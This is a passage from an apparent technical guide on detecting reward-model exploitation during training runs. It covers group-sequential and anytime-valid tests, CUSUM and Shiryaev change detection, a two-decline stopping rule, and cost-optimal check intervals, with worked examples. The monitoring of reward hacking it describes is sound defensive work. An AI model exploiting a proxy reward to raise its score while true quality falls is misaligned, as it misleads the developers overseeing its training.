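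The method also directs more trials to the controllers in the comparisons with the largest remaining shares. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with comparable guarantees. The researchers can use simulator scores to set the initial shares if they do so before the real trials begin. A misleading simulator then wastes trials but does not raise the error rate.

### Planning the looks in advance

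Suppose the developer wants to know whether the checkpoint from step 750 is worse than the one from step 500. Both checkpoints are fixed, so the developer can collect ratings of both in batches and stop when the answer is clear. A *group-sequential test* sets a threshold in advance for each look at the results, so that the chance of a false alarm across all the looks is 5%.

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. For five looks and a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate, it is about 2.12 standard errors. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes with each look. At look *k* of five, it is about 1.75 × √(5/k) standard errors, which falls from 3.92 to 1.75. The table gives the fall in gold score that would raise an alarm in the example run if the developer bought 300 ratings per checkpoint in each batch.

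| Ratings per checkpoint so far | Repeated 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.134 | 0.173 | 0.320 |
| 600 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| 900 | 0.078 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 1,200 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 1,500 | 0.060 | 0.077 | 0.064 |

Pocock's threshold suits sudden failures. If an exploit has lowered the score by 0.4 units, it raises an alarm on the first batch more than 99% of the time, compared with 84% for O'Brien and Fleming's. For a slow decline, O'Brien and Fleming's is better because the last look is almost as sensitive as a single test with all the ratings. For the same power, O'Brien and Fleming's needs only a few percent more ratings than a single test, while Pocock's needs about a fifth more.

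Both rules assume a fixed number of looks at equal intervals. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed schedule with an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the 5% the researcher may have used by the time a given fraction of the data is in. The simplest is 0.05 × *s*, where *s* is that fraction. At each look, the researcher sets the threshold so that the test uses only the amount added since the last look. The researcher can add an unplanned look, which also uses part of the 5%, but must not choose its timing based on the scores so far.

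When each check looks at a new checkpoint, the developer can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the checks. The total chance of a false alarm is then at most the sum of the shares, however the checks overlap. Ten equal shares of 0.5% raise the threshold from 1.645 to 2.576 standard errors, so each check needs 74% more ratings to keep 90% power. For example, detecting the 10.8% fall takes about 2,540 ratings per checkpoint instead of 1,460.

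The developer can also set the shares according to how much a false alarm would cost at each check. If the example run would have kept to Gao and colleagues' curve, a false alarm at step 100 loses about $305,000 in quality, after subtracting the training costs saved. The loss falls to about $112,000 at step 200 and about $22,000 at step 300. After step 389, further training would have cost more than the quality it added was worth, so a false alarm costs nothing. The developer could allow 0.1% at each of the first two checks and 0.3% at the third, leaving 4.5% for the other seven.

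This makes early exploits harder to detect. With 100 ratings for each of the two checkpoints, the first two checks would raise an alarm only for a fall of at least 0.44 units, compared with 0.36 with equal shares. A developer who fears early exploits more than lost training should use more of the budget at the beginning, or run a separate test for the exploit.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

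Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, has no fixed number of looks at all. After every pair of ratings, one for each checkpoint, the developer asks how much more probable the results are if the gold score has fallen by Δ than if it has not changed. For normally distributed ratings, each pair adds

(Δ / 2σ²)(d − Δ/2)

to the logarithm of that ratio, where d is the reference's rating minus the new checkpoint's. The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches ln((1 − b)/a) and concludes that there has been no such fall when it drops to ln(b/(1 − a)). With a false-alarm rate *a* of 5% and a miss rate *b* of 10%, these limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

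For the 10.8% fall, the test needs an average of about 810 ratings per checkpoint if the score has fallen and 680 if it has not, compared with 1,460 for the fixed-size test. If the true fall is half of Δ, the evidence favours neither conclusion, so the average rises to about 1,110 and some tests need many more. The developer also has to receive the ratings in small batches, which is easy with a model judge and harder with people working in shifts.

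Wald's test requires the developer to specify Δ and the distribution of the ratings. *Anytime-valid* tests drop most of these assumptions. One of them is N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, designed for comparing robot controllers. Its logic is that of a gambler who bets, before each pair of trials, that one controller will do better. To look for a decline, the developer bets on the reference. The capital X starts at 1, and after each pair it becomes

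Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · [1 + ξ(r_ref − r_new)]

where r_ref and r_new are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1. If the new controller is at least as good as the reference, the gambler cannot expect to gain money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of X ever reaching 1/a is at most *a*. For a 5% rate, the developer raises an alarm when X reaches 20, and can look after every trial, stop at any time or add more trials later.

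In the earlier paired comparison, only the reference succeeds in 25% of cases and only the new controller in 5%. With ξ = 2/3, the capital grows by two thirds in the first case and shrinks to a third in the second. It reaches 20 after about 41 pairs on average, or slightly more, compared with 56 for the fixed-size test. The developer would not know the best ξ beforehand, so N-SCORE adjusts it using the completed trials, which requires some extra trials.

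Snyder and colleagues applied several such tests to existing data comparing controllers that were pretrained and then fine-tuned with controllers trained from scratch. The data covered five tasks on real robots, with 50 trials per controller on each task. If a test never reached a decision on a task, they counted all of that task's trials.

| Test and type of score | Hardware trials used, of 500 | Simulated trials used, of 2,000 |
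|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |

STEP, the sequential test from the 2025 paper, is for success-or-failure trials where the maximum number of trials is set in advance. It does slightly better than N-SCORE on such trials because anytime-valid tests like N-SCORE have a false-alarm rate below the permitted limit. Giving partial credit saved more trials than the choice between the two tests did.

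The savings varied by task. With partial credit, N-SCORE reached a decision after 12 trials per controller for setting up breakfast, but had not reached one after 50 for a task with a bicycle rotor. The percentage savings also depend on the planned 50 trials per controller, a number Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary. With partial credit, an older anytime-valid method used 260 hardware trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE. N-SCORE was clearly faster on some comparisons with continuous rewards.

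The paper's main theorem is incorrectly stated as a limit on the probability that there is no improvement when the test reports one. The proof instead limits the probability that the test reports an improvement when there is none. The difference matters when interpreting an alarm. If 20 of 100 runs diverge and a test has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises 18 true alarms and 4 false ones on average, so about 18% of its alarms are false.

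A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to an interval. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable at one sample size chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. For normally distributed ratings, one standard version, which goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, has a half-width for the difference between two checkpoints of

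σ√2 · √( (n + m) ln((n + m)/(m a²)) ) / n

where *n* is the number of ratings per checkpoint, *a* is 0.05 and *m* is a constant that the developer fixes beforehand. With *m* = 200, the half-width in the example run is 0.28 units after 300 ratings and 0.11 after 1,500. Ordinary intervals would be 0.16 and 0.07.

The interval has to be wider to stay valid whenever the developer checks it. The developer can then raise an alarm as soon as the whole interval indicates a fall, or stop buying ratings once the interval excludes any fall large enough to matter.

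### When the fall can begin at any step

All of these tests address a fixed question, such as whether one checkpoint is worse than another. During a run, we need to know whether the model has begun to get worse, and at which step. A test that adds up evidence from the start is slow to detect a fall, because every earlier healthy check counts as evidence against one, and the new evidence must first cancel out the old.

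Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, review the methods for this problem, which began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. It is simple, but slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. E. S. Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) adds up the evidence but never lets the total drop below zero:

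Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + ln L(xₙ₊₁)), W₀ = 0

Here xₙ₊₁ is the newest score and L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of that score after the change divided by its probability before. W stays near zero during a healthy run, so a decline starts to raise it almost immediately. The developer raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold *h*. With h = ln(1/α), a healthy run goes at least 1/α checks on average before a false alarm.

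To apply this to the example run, suppose the developer has re-rated the checkpoint from step 400 so thoroughly that its score of 0.98 is practically exact. Each check then buys 100 ratings, which give a standard error *s* of 0.1 units. The developer wants to detect a fall δ of 0.2 units. If *f* is the measured fall from the reference, then

ln L = (δ/s²)(f − δ/2) = 20(f − 0.1)

A threshold of 5.3 (ln 200) keeps the chance of a false alarm over ten checks to at most 5%. Suppose an exploit takes hold after step 600, spreads to a fifth of the outputs, lowers the true score of each by 1 unit and then stops spreading. The average true score drops from 0.98 to 0.78. The measured scores in the table are invented and differ from the true scores by less than 0.1.

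| Step | Score | Fall from reference | ln L | W | Sum without the reset | Probability of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 4% |
| 600 | 1.04 | −0.06 | −3.2 | 0 | −4.2 | 1% |
| 700 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 42% |
| 800 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 900 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 99.9% |

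W passes 5.3 at step 900, the third check after the fall. Without the reset, the two healthy checks would have delayed the alarm past the end of the run. Testing each check separately at a 0.5% false-alarm rate would also have raised no alarm, because the largest measured fall is 0.24 units and the test requires 0.26.

The expected detection delay is roughly *h* divided by the average evidence per check after the change. That average is δ²/(2s²), which is 2 here, so the delay is about 2.7 checks. With 400 ratings per check, the average would be four times as large, and a single check would usually be enough.

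The developer has to choose δ carefully because the average ln L is positive only for falls larger than δ/2. This CUSUM would therefore be very slow to detect a lasting fall of 0.05 units. Errors in the reference also shift the average ln L. If the developer had rated the reference only 100 times and overestimated it by 0.1 units, one standard error, W would no longer tend to fall in a healthy run, and the CUSUM would eventually raise a false alarm.

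If the size of the fall is unknown, the developer can use a generalised version that considers every possible onset and, for each, the size of fall that best fits the scores. This version has no simple recursion, so the developer must keep all the earlier scores, which is easy in a run with ten checks.

The last column of the table comes from a method that Albert Shiryaev developed. It calculates the probability *p* that onset has already happened, given the scores so far. The developer supplies ρ, the chance that onset occurs between one check and the next if it has not happened yet. Each check updates *p* in two steps:

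p̃ = pₙ + (1 − pₙ)ρ

pₙ₊₁ = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

The first allows for an onset since the last check, and the second uses the new score. If the model is correct, raising the alarm when *p* reaches 95% keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%. In the table, which uses ρ = 10%, *p* is 94% at step 800 and the alarm comes at step 900, as it does with CUSUM. The alarm would have come at step 800 with ρ = 20%, and still at step 900 with ρ = 5%.

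Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm if the chance of onset is constant and the developer knows the distributions before and after the change. They add that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. A developer with records of similar runs can estimate ρ from them. Without such records, CUSUM is easier to defend because it needs no estimate of when onset is likely.

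Neither rule detects small changes quickly. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustrations, the average of a noisy sequence shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, and Shiryaev's rule detects it after about 500 more samples. In the example run, that shift would be 0.1 units, and 500 ratings would cost $2,500.

### Two declines in a row

In *EvalStop*, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule in which a computing cluster's scheduler stops a training job when its score falls at two evaluations in a row. The scheduler keeps the job's best checkpoint and gives its processors to other jobs. The rule needs no reference, likelihood or prior probability. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a simplified change detector, and they preferred it to CUSUM because operators can easily understand a threshold that counts bad evaluations.

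The test used a simulated cluster with 64 processors and 200 jobs, and was repeated with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of these, 60% were diverging runs, whose scores peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. The other 40% were healthy, and their scores rose throughout apart from noise. The software evaluated these jobs every 15% of the way through and had no information about which were diverging.

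The rule stopped 99% of diverging jobs (recall), and 98% of the jobs it stopped were diverging (precision). Its false-positive rate was 1.5%. Adding the rule to the scheduler reduced the share of computing spent after a job's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%, and jobs finished 9% sooner on average.

The 1.5% seems to be a share of all jobs that were not diverging, including simpler kinds of fine-tuning. A rule that stopped every reinforcement-learning job at a fixed point had a rate of only 64.5% on the same measure, but its rate would have been 100% if the measure had covered only healthy reinforcement-learning runs. The published rates imply that the two-decline rule stopped roughly 2.3% of the healthy reinforcement-learning runs.

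Zhang and colleagues then varied the noise in the evaluation scores.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

They consider values of at most 0.05 realistic for language-model benchmarks. When they varied the share of diverging runs among the reinforcement-learning jobs from 20% to 80%, precision ranged from 89% to 99%.

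They also varied the number of consecutive declines needed to stop a job. A single decline stopped 127 jobs, but only about 92 jobs were diverging, so at least 35 of the stops were false alarms. Two declines stopped 93 jobs, three stopped 57, four stopped 2 and five stopped none. A job that peaks more than halfway through has only about three evaluations left in which to decline, so the stricter settings could rarely stop it.

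The interval between evaluations mattered for the same reason. Evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, while the standard interval saved 10% and evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

#### The rule on a flat plateau

The healthy scores in these simulations keep rising, but the gold score in the example run is almost flat around step 500, so it is reasonable to test a plateau too. Suppose the true score is constant and the errors at each check are independent and identically distributed. Any three successive scores can then come in six equally likely orders, and only one of these has two declines in a row, so the chance that a set of three checks triggers the rule is 1/6.

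For a longer run, one can count the orderings that contain no two declines in a row. Of the 720 orderings of six scores, 349 contain none, so the rule stops a flat run of six checks in the other 371, or 52% of the time. The same method gives the other figures.

| Checks on a flat plateau | False alarm, two declines in a row | False alarm, three declines in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 29% | 4% |
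| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |

These figures do not depend on the size of the noise, so buying more ratings doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues' standard interval allows six evaluations by the time a job is 90% complete, so the rule would have stopped about half of any flat runs in their simulation. The rule's low false-positive rate depends on the scores of healthy runs rising fast enough to outweigh the noise.

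Stopping on a true plateau does little harm. But if the alarm also goes off on plateaus, the developer can no longer treat it as evidence of divergence, and may spend time looking for an exploit that doesn't exist. Real curves can also flatten for a while and then rise again.

In the example run, the rule performs only moderately even when the true score is changing. With 100 ratings per check, the scores at steps 300, 400 and 500 show two declines about 6% of the time, although the true score is still rising. The scores at steps 600, 700 and 800 do so only about 40% of the time, although the true score falls from 0.98 to 0.85 on the slow curve. If an exploit lowers the score once and then stops spreading, the rule has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm at the second check after the fall. The scores in the CUSUM example happen to trigger the rule at step 800, one check before CUSUM raises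 an alarm.

The developer can make the rule much safer by requiring not only two declines in a row but also a last score at least 1.645 standard errors below a well-measured reference. On a flat plateau, this reduces the chance that three given checks trigger an alarm from 17% to 2.4%. Unlike the original rule, the new condition benefits from extra ratings, because a smaller standard error lets it detect smaller falls. However, it delays alarms during a slow decline, when the score may fall twice before it is that far below the reference.

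Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other weaknesses. They say the main missing test is replaying the rule on records of real training runs. They assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent between evaluations, and expect that occasional large errors or correlated ones would cause more false alarms. They think two declines would probably be an inadequate threshold if the noise had a standard deviation above 0.15. In that case, they suggest thresholds that account for each score's uncertainty, and mention Bayesian change detection, the family that includes Shiryaev's rule.

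## Deciding how often to check

Most of the examples so far used a fixed interval of 100 steps between checks. A shorter interval catches divergence sooner, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, but requires more ratings and creates more chances for a false alarm. The best interval depends on the price of a check, the chance that divergence begins, the harm from a late alarm and the power of each check.

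### The interval for a sudden onset

Suppose a healthy run has the same probability λ of onset at every step. After onset, each further step costs the developer *m* dollars until the alarm. A check costs *c* dollars and detects the problem with power *p*.

If the developer checks every *h* steps, onset comes on average halfway between two checks, so the next check is h/2 steps away. If that check misses the problem, the developer has to wait another *h* steps for the next one. It takes 1/p checks on average to detect the problem, so the average delay is

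h/2 + h(1/p − 1) = h(1/p − 1/2)

*Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023) gives the same expression for factory control charts. The average delay is three quarters of the interval between checks at a power of 80%, and half the interval even with a perfect check.

For every healthy step, the developer can then expect to pay

c/h + λm · h(1/p − 1/2)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second the cost of late alarms. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

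h = √( c / (λm(1/p − 1/2)) )

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the developer spends as much on checks as late alarms can be expected to cost.

In the example run, a check with 400 ratings costs $2,000. The developer saves checkpoints, so a late alarm wastes only the $500 per step spent on computing. If λ is 1/1,000, or about one onset per planned run, and *p* is 0.8, the best interval is √(2,000/0.375), or about 73 steps. Checks and late alarms each cost about $27 per healthy step, together adding 11% to the price of training.

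Checking a healthy run can also raise a false alarm. If this happens with probability *a* and costs *F*, the effective cost of a check is *c* + *aF*. With a 5% chance of a $10,000 false alarm, the effective cost rises to $2,500 and the best interval to about 82 steps. Rounding this up to 100 steps raises the expected cost by 2%.

The $10,000 is a guess at the cost of pausing the run to investigate. If every alarm ended the run, a false alarm at step 100 would cost about $305,000, as calculated earlier, and the best interval at that stage would be about 214 steps. Frequent early checks therefore make sense only if the developer confirms an alarm before ending the run or sets a strict threshold.

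The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of detecting the problem. If the developer has underestimated the reference checkpoint's score, every later check is more likely to miss a fall, and the average delay is longer than the formula predicts. For a CUSUM, which adds up evidence from several checks, the average number of checks needed to detect the problem after onset replaces 1/p in the formula. The earlier CUSUM needed about 2.7 checks of 100 ratings each. At $500 per check, and ignoring false alarms, the best interval between checks would be about 20 steps.

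If checks were free, the best interval would be as short as possible. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) finds, in a numerical example of a production process, that the best interval lengthens as samples cost more. In the same example, when samples are costly and the interval is badly chosen, the best decision is not to start the process at all. A developer who can afford only one or two checks may likewise have to decide whether to start a training run.

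### Duncan's control charts

The calculation comes from factory quality control. According to *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts* (Murthy and Rambabu, 1997), A. J. Duncan introduced the economic design of control charts in 1956. Until then, engineers had usually set the sample size and alarm threshold by statistical criteria alone, but Duncan chose them and the sampling interval to maximise the factory's income.

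*Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error* reproduces his formula. From the hourly income of a healthy process, Duncan subtracted

(λMτ + aT/h + λW) / (1 + λτ) + (b + kn)/h

Here λ is the rate at which faults occur, M the hourly loss while a fault persists, and τ the average time a fault lasts. T is the cost of investigating a false alarm and W the cost of finding a real fault. A sample of *n* items costs b + kn.

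If faults are rare and factories find them fairly quickly, λτ is small and the denominator is close to 1. Duncan's formula then becomes the sum of two terms above, with the false-alarm cost included, if we replace τ with h(1/p − 1/2) and leave out W, which hardly affects the interval. The formula has a denominator because a process that already has a fault can't develop the same one again. In the example run, keeping the denominator lengthens the best interval from 82 to about 87 steps and makes a negligible difference to the expected cost.

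Duncan's factory repairs each fault and continues, while a training run that stops at the first alarm has at most one fault. The best interval between checks is nearly the same in both cases, because ending the run early reduces the expected number of checks and the expected loss from late alarms in the same proportion. The formula is inaccurate only near the planned end of the run, where a late alarm can't waste more steps than remain.

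Murthy and Rambabu also count the time it takes to collect a sample and interpret it. In a training run, this is the time raters need to return their scores. If training continues for 50 steps in the meantime, every real alarm comes 50 steps later and costs another $25,000. The delay doesn't affect the best interval, because it is the same however often the developer checks. The developer can avoid the cost by pausing training or using faster raters.

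In two iron foundries, Murthy and Rambabu compared the best design with a conventional one that sampled 30 castings every hour. For one product, the best design sampled every 1.33 hours and cut the expected cost from 204 to 175 rupees per hour. For the other, it sampled every 0.39 hours and cut the cost from 119 to 79 rupees. These costs come from the model. The savings are not due to the interval alone, because the new designs also changed the alarm threshold and slightly changed the sample size.

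Murthy and Rambabu use a square-root formula only as the starting point for a computer search. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2008), in *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes*, tested how close such a formula comes to the exact optimum. Their formula reduces to the one above when production runs are long, false alarms are few and repair costs are negligible. The interval it gave was always too short, but by at most about 9% when the best interval was less than a fifth of the average time to a fault, and this error hardly affected the expected profit. In the example run, the best interval is about a twelfth of the average time to a fault. But the example run would have about one fault on average, whereas the shortest production runs they tested would have had ten.

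### If the estimates are wrong

The developer may know the price of a rating exactly but can only guess λ, the probability of onset. Because the best interval is proportional to 1/√λ, an estimate of λ that is four times too low makes the chosen interval only twice as long as it should be. An interval *k* times the best one multiplies the expected cost by (k + 1/k)/2, so an interval twice or half the best length raises the expected cost by 25%.

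The table shows how the best interval changes if one input is four times larger or smaller than planned. The percentages are the extra cost of keeping the planned 82-step interval.

| Input | Planned value | Best interval if four times larger | Best interval if four times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of ratings per check | $2,000 | 151 steps (19%) | 52 steps (11%) |
| Cost of a false alarm | $10,000 | 103 steps (3%) | 75 steps (under 1%) |
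| Probability of onset per step | 1/1,000 | 41 steps (25%) | 163 steps (25%) |
| Loss per step after onset | $500 | 41 steps (25%) | 163 steps (25%) |
| Power | 0.8 | impossible | 33 steps (43%) |

Overestimating power raises the expected cost more than the other mistakes do. A check with 20% power takes five attempts on average to detect the problem, so the developer should confirm that the planned number of ratings is large enough for the size of fall the check has to detect. Errors in several estimates can also compound. If the probability of onset and the loss per step are both four times their planned values, the best interval is about 20 steps, and keeping the planned interval of 82 steps more than doubles the expected cost.

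Murthy and Rambabu found similar behaviour in their foundry model. A higher false-alarm cost lengthened the best interval, more frequent faults shortened it, and errors in the cost estimates did little harm.

A developer can roughly estimate λ from earlier runs by dividing the number of onsets by the total number of healthy steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted exploits, six runs diverged after a total of 1,514 healthy steps, which gives an estimate of about 1/250. Including the two runs that never diverged would lower it. If all earlier runs stayed healthy, for *N* steps in total, the 95% upper confidence limit on λ is about 3/*N*. Three healthy runs of 1,000 steps each therefore can't rule out the 1/1,000 in the example.

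### More ratings or more frequent checks

With a fixed number of ratings per hundred steps, the developer can run small checks often or larger ones less often. Weiler (1952) derived a formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*. For the example run, the developer can find the best combination of sample size and interval by calculating the power and best interval for several sample sizes.

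Suppose the reference checkpoint's score is practically exact, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $10,000, and an exploit lowers the average score by a fixed amount.

| Fall in average score | Best number of ratings per check | Best interval | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | 65 | 54 steps | 94% |
| 0.2 units | 175 | 63 steps | 84% |
| 0.1 units | 475 | 79 steps | 70% |

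To detect a smaller fall, the developer should mostly buy more ratings per check. A fall a quarter as large requires about seven times as many ratings, but the interval between checks should be only one and a half times as long. When the fall is 0.1 units, it is cheaper to let three in ten checks miss it and rely on the next check than to buy enough ratings for 90% power.

The assumption of a fixed fall doesn't hold for a slow decline, because at first the fall is too small for any check within the budget to detect. Checking every 20 steps would mostly add early checks with almost no power. A developer who expects only a slow decline should make fewer, larger checks and place them where the fall would be large enough to detect. If either pattern is possible, the developer can use small, frequent checks to look for exploits and an occasional large one to look for a slow decline.

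### When onset becomes more likely

The best interval is proportional to 1/√λ, so it should change if λ, the probability of onset at each step, changes during the run. Suppose λ is 1/4,000 for the first 400 steps, while the model is still learning the basics, and 1/500 after that. The best interval is then 163 steps in the first part and 58 in the second. This saves about 8% compared with the best fixed interval, so varying the interval is worthwhile only if the developer has good reason to believe that the rates differ.

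The larger savings come from using the result of each check to schedule the next one. A good score makes it less likely that onset has already happened, so the next check can wait. A doubtful score makes it more likely, so the developer should check again soon.

Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, extended Shiryaev's rule in this way. Let π be the probability that onset has already happened. (Earlier this was *p*, which now stands for power.) At regular opportunities to check, the developer updates π and compares it with two thresholds:

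- If π is below the lower threshold, skip the next check.
- If π is between the thresholds, make the next check.
- If π is above the upper threshold, raise the alarm.

After skipping a check, the developer applies only the first of Shiryaev's two updates, which raises π to account for ρ, the chance of onset between two opportunities.

This example reuses the CUSUM setup, with the same reference, 100 ratings per check and ln L = 20(f − 0.1), where *f* is the measured fall. A check is possible every 20 steps, so ρ is about 2%. The lower threshold is 10% and the upper 95%. The measured falls in the table are invented.

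| Step | What the developer does | Measured fall | Probability of onset afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420–520 | Skips six opportunities | | Rises from 2% to 11% |
| 540 | Checks | 0.00 | 2% |
| 560–640 | Skips five opportunities | | Rises from 4% to 11% |
| 660 | Checks | 0.20 | 53% |
| 680 | Checks | 0.15 | 76% |
| 700 | Checks and raises the alarm | 0.25 | 98% |

The developer makes four checks for $2,000 instead of fifteen for $7,500. After the first doubtful score, the interval between checks drops from 120 steps to 20. The shorter interval requires scores to arrive within 20 training steps, which is easier with a gold reward model or hidden tests than with human raters.

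Banerjee and Veeravalli found that this rule needed up to 70% fewer observations before the change than Shiryaev's original rule, with an average delay at most 10% longer. It also clearly beat skipping observations at random. They found cases where the rule is not optimal only when the chance of onset between observations was unrealistically high, such as 70%. They also show that, unless the limits are severe, the developer can set the two thresholds separately, choosing the upper one from the acceptable probability of a false alarm and the lower one from the budget for checks.

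The developer may prefer to choose the next interval from a list, such as 200, 100, 50 or 20 steps. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) analyses this version, with a penalty for each measurement, each step of delay and a false alarm. If the penalty is the same for every measurement and onset is equally likely at every step, then under a technical condition on the measurements the best policy divides the range of π into bands. The interval is longest in the lowest band and shorter in each higher band, and the developer stops in the top band. The developer only has to find the boundaries between the bands, which Krishnamurthy suggests estimating by simulation.

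Sometimes the number of checks is fixed in advance, as when the developer has booked raters for eight sessions. Geng, Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection with Sampling Right Constraints*, worked out the best policy for this case. After each check, the developer raises an alarm if π is above a threshold and otherwise chooses the time of the next check to minimise the expected remaining cost. They prove that it is never best to raise an alarm between checks while any are left, so a developer who grows suspicious should use one of the remaining checks before stopping.

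All of these rules need an estimate of how likely onset is. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removes this requirement by modifying CUSUM. The modified version lets the running total go negative, down to a fixed limit, instead of resetting it to zero. While the total is below zero, it skips checks and adds a constant μ at each skipped opportunity. Checking resumes when the total is back at zero.

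Suppose μ is 0.4 in the example and the total is zero. A score equal to the reference adds −2 to the total, so the developer skips five opportunities, or 100 steps. A score 0.05 lower adds −1, so the developer skips only three. A smaller μ means longer breaks and fewer checks. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, the method's worst-case delay approaches that of the best method that never skips.

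This method still requires the developer to specify what the scores look like after onset. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) handles an unknown change by designing for the case that is hardest to detect. In the example run, that would be the smallest fall the developer cares about, since larger falls provide stronger evidence. On public-health data about the onset of a pandemic, their method performed almost as well as a version that used every observation.

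The theory assumes that scores have a constant average before onset. In the first half of the example run, the gold score is still rising, so a new checkpoint may score higher than an old reference even if an exploit has lowered its score. During that period, the developer should compare each score with the curve expected from earlier runs, or check specifically for exploits.

### Adjusting the interval to the proxy's record

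Engineers have a similar problem when they optimise a design, such as the shape of a wing, with a fast approximate model and can only occasionally afford an accurate simulation. *Trust-region model management* sets how far the optimiser may move before the next accurate simulation. After each round, the engineer calculates

r = actual improvement / improvement predicted by the approximate model

A ratio near 1 means the approximate model predicted well, so the next round can be longer. A low ratio means the next round should be shorter, and a negative one means the design got worse, so the engineer returns to the previous one. In a common version, a ratio above 3/4 doubles the limit, a ratio below 1/4 halves it, and anything in between leaves it unchanged.

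In a training run, the change in the gold score is the actual improvement, and the change in the proxy score is the predicted improvement. The limit can be a number of steps or a KL distance from the last checkpoint, which is closer to the original method. The table applies the rule to the example run, using gold scores from Gao and colleagues' curve and invented proxy scores.

| Steps | Rise in proxy | Rise in gold score | Ratio | What the developer does next |
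|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.95 | Trains for 200 steps |
| 100–300 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.65 | Trains for 200 steps |
| 300–500 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Trains for 100 steps |
| 500–600 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.10 | Returns to step 500 and trains for 50 steps |

These are true gold scores, but the developer has only noisy measurements. With 400 ratings for each checkpoint, the measured rise in gold score has a standard error of 0.07 units. In the last round, the ratio's standard error is therefore 0.35, so the measured ratio could easily be 0.25, and the developer would then continue from step 600. Engineers rarely have this problem because their simulators usually give the same result each time. With noisy gold scores, the ratio is useful only when the proxy has risen by several times the standard error of the gold measurement.

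A ratio below 1 can also be normal. If half of every gain in the proxy is harmless noise, as in Gao and colleagues' calculation with equal variances, the ratio stays near 0.5 while the gold score rises steadily. The developer should therefore look for a drop from the run's usual ratio. Engineers typically correct the approximate model after each accurate simulation so that the two agree at the current design. In most training runs, though, the proxy stays the same, and a shorter round doesn't make it more accurate.

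Evolutionary optimisation, which repeatedly selects and varies a population of designs, offers a related method called *evolution control*. The optimiser scores most designs with the approximate model and a few with the accurate one. It can use the accurate model on some designs in every generation, or on all designs in some generations. If the approximate model's recent errors are large, the optimiser uses the accurate one more often. One simple rule is

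number of true evaluations = minimum + (error / largest acceptable error) × (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a developer wants to check between one and five of every ten checkpoints. If the recent error is 40% of the largest acceptable error, the rule gives 1 + 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 2.6 checks, which rounds up to 3. The developer can measure the error as the growth in the proxy-gold gap since the last check, because a constant gap does no harm.

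Both methods respond to errors that have already appeared. This suits a slow decline but is dangerous before a sudden onset, because a series of good ratios leads to the longest rounds when the developer has no warning of an exploit. Setting a maximum interval with the square-root formula limits this risk. The two-threshold rule doesn't need a separate maximum because the probability of onset rises with every skipped check.

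### When a late alarm costs more than computing

The 82-step interval applies only if the developer can return to a good checkpoint. Otherwise, *m* must also include the lost quality. In the earlier example of sudden onset, that loss is about $4,000 per step, so *m* rises from $500 to $4,500 and the best interval drops to 27 steps. Saving checkpoints therefore lets the developer check a third as often.

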